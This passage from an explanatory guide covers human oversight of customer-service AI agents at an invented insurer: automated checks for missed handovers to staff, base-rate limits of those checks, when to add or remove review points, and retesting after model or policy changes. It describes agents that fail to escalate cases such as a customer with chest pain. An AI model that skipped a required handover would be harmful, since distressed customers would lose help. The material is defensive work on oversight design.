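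The 286 test conversations include 69 missed handovers and 70 unneeded ones. When given only the rule, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, judged 56% of the conversations correctly, hardly better than guessing. It reached 82% with SCOPE's program, although a rival method for building such programs reached 86%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 91% with a program that Mazza and Levi had built using the smaller model. GPT-5.5 reached 89% when given the whole rule and plenty of time to reason. On this task, running SCOPE's program with an inexpensive model cost about a 46th as much as using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

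Almost half of the test conversations contained a mistake, but mistakes should be much rarer in real ones. If 300 of the invented insurer's 30,000 closed contacts were missed handovers, and a check were right 91% of the time on both good and bad contacts, it would catch 273 missed handovers but also flag 2,673 contacts with nothing wrong. Only about one flagged contact in 11 would be a missed handover, so the insurer couldn't rely on the check alone. But an auditor reading flagged contacts would find missed handovers about nine times as often as one reading contacts chosen at random.

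The check also only tests for the rules it is given. Without a rule about deaths, it would pass the agent's conversation with the widow, because she asked once and got what she asked for. The insurer therefore keeps its random sample, the only one of these methods that can find a problem nobody has anticipated.

### When to add or remove an intervention point

The evidence needed to remove a point depends on why the point exists.

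| Why the point exists | What would justify removing or relaxing it |
|---|---|
| The agent makes too many mistakes | Its accuracy on checked cases is clearly above the handover threshold |
| Requests are unclear | A new question, or a fact from the records, now settles them |
| The decision involves discretion | Someone with authority has written a rule or set a budget for it |
| Customers are distressed | Most decline the offer of a person, and audits find no harm among those who do |
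| The law requires a person | The law has changed |

Suppose the insurer wants to stop reviewing a kind of refund where an error costs £200. The accuracy threshold is 0.93, and the 200 cases it checked earlier left too much doubt about whether the agent met it. The insurer now lets the agent decide 1,000 refunds, and staff check each one before paying it. The agent gets 970 right, so its true accuracy is probably between 0.96 and 0.98, and the insurer can remove the review. It continues to check 20 of these refunds a month because staff will no longer see them routinely.

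If reviewers approve 99% of drafts, the agent may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The insurer can find out which by putting deliberate errors in some drafts and checking whether reviewers catch them. The insurer would save almost nothing by removing a trigger that rarely fires, since ten handovers a month cost only £80.

Adding a point can take much less evidence. If an audit finds one case in which a customer had chest pain and the agent helped only with her baggage claim, the insurer should add a trigger the same day. It can't know how common such cases are, but a mistaken trigger causes only a few extra handovers, while a customer could die if the insurer waits for a larger sample. The insurer reviews each emergency addition after three months so that hasty triggers don't accumulate and fill the queue. It also checks that staff can handle the extra handovers, and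 if they can't, it removes less urgent triggers first.

### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to the model, instructions and policy tested. In the tests by Mazza and Levi, the same handover program was right 72% to 91% of the time, depending on which of five models answered its questions. A new model may also report confidence on a different scale, so a cut-off that suited the old one may send too many or too few cases to staff. A change of policy can make the test itself wrong. If the invented insurer extended its full-refund period from 14 days to 21, an agent that correctly refunded a customer on day 18 would fail a test still based on the old rule.

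McKinsey reports that companies often need to adjust AI agents already in use every couple of days. The insurer can't repeat a 54-hour audit that often, so it keeps a set of 400 past contacts with agreed answers, including every severe missed handover it has found. Software replays these contacts after each adjustment, and the change doesn't go live if the agent misses a required handover. When the policy changes, staff correct the affected answers before the replay. A new model, policy or tool also requires a new audit of closed contacts once it is in use.

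Before switching models, the insurer runs the new one on last month's contacts without letting it reply to anyone. Suppose the new model would keep 1,200 contacts that the old one handed over and hand over 200 that the old one kept, a net drop of 1,000 handovers. Staff read 100 of the 1,200 and find that 15 needed a person, which suggests about 180 missed handovers a month. Eleven of the 15 came from customers who wanted to remove a partner's access to a joint policy, which can be a sign of abuse. The insurer makes that request a fixed trigger, so it always goes to a person, and repeats the comparison before deciding whether to switch.
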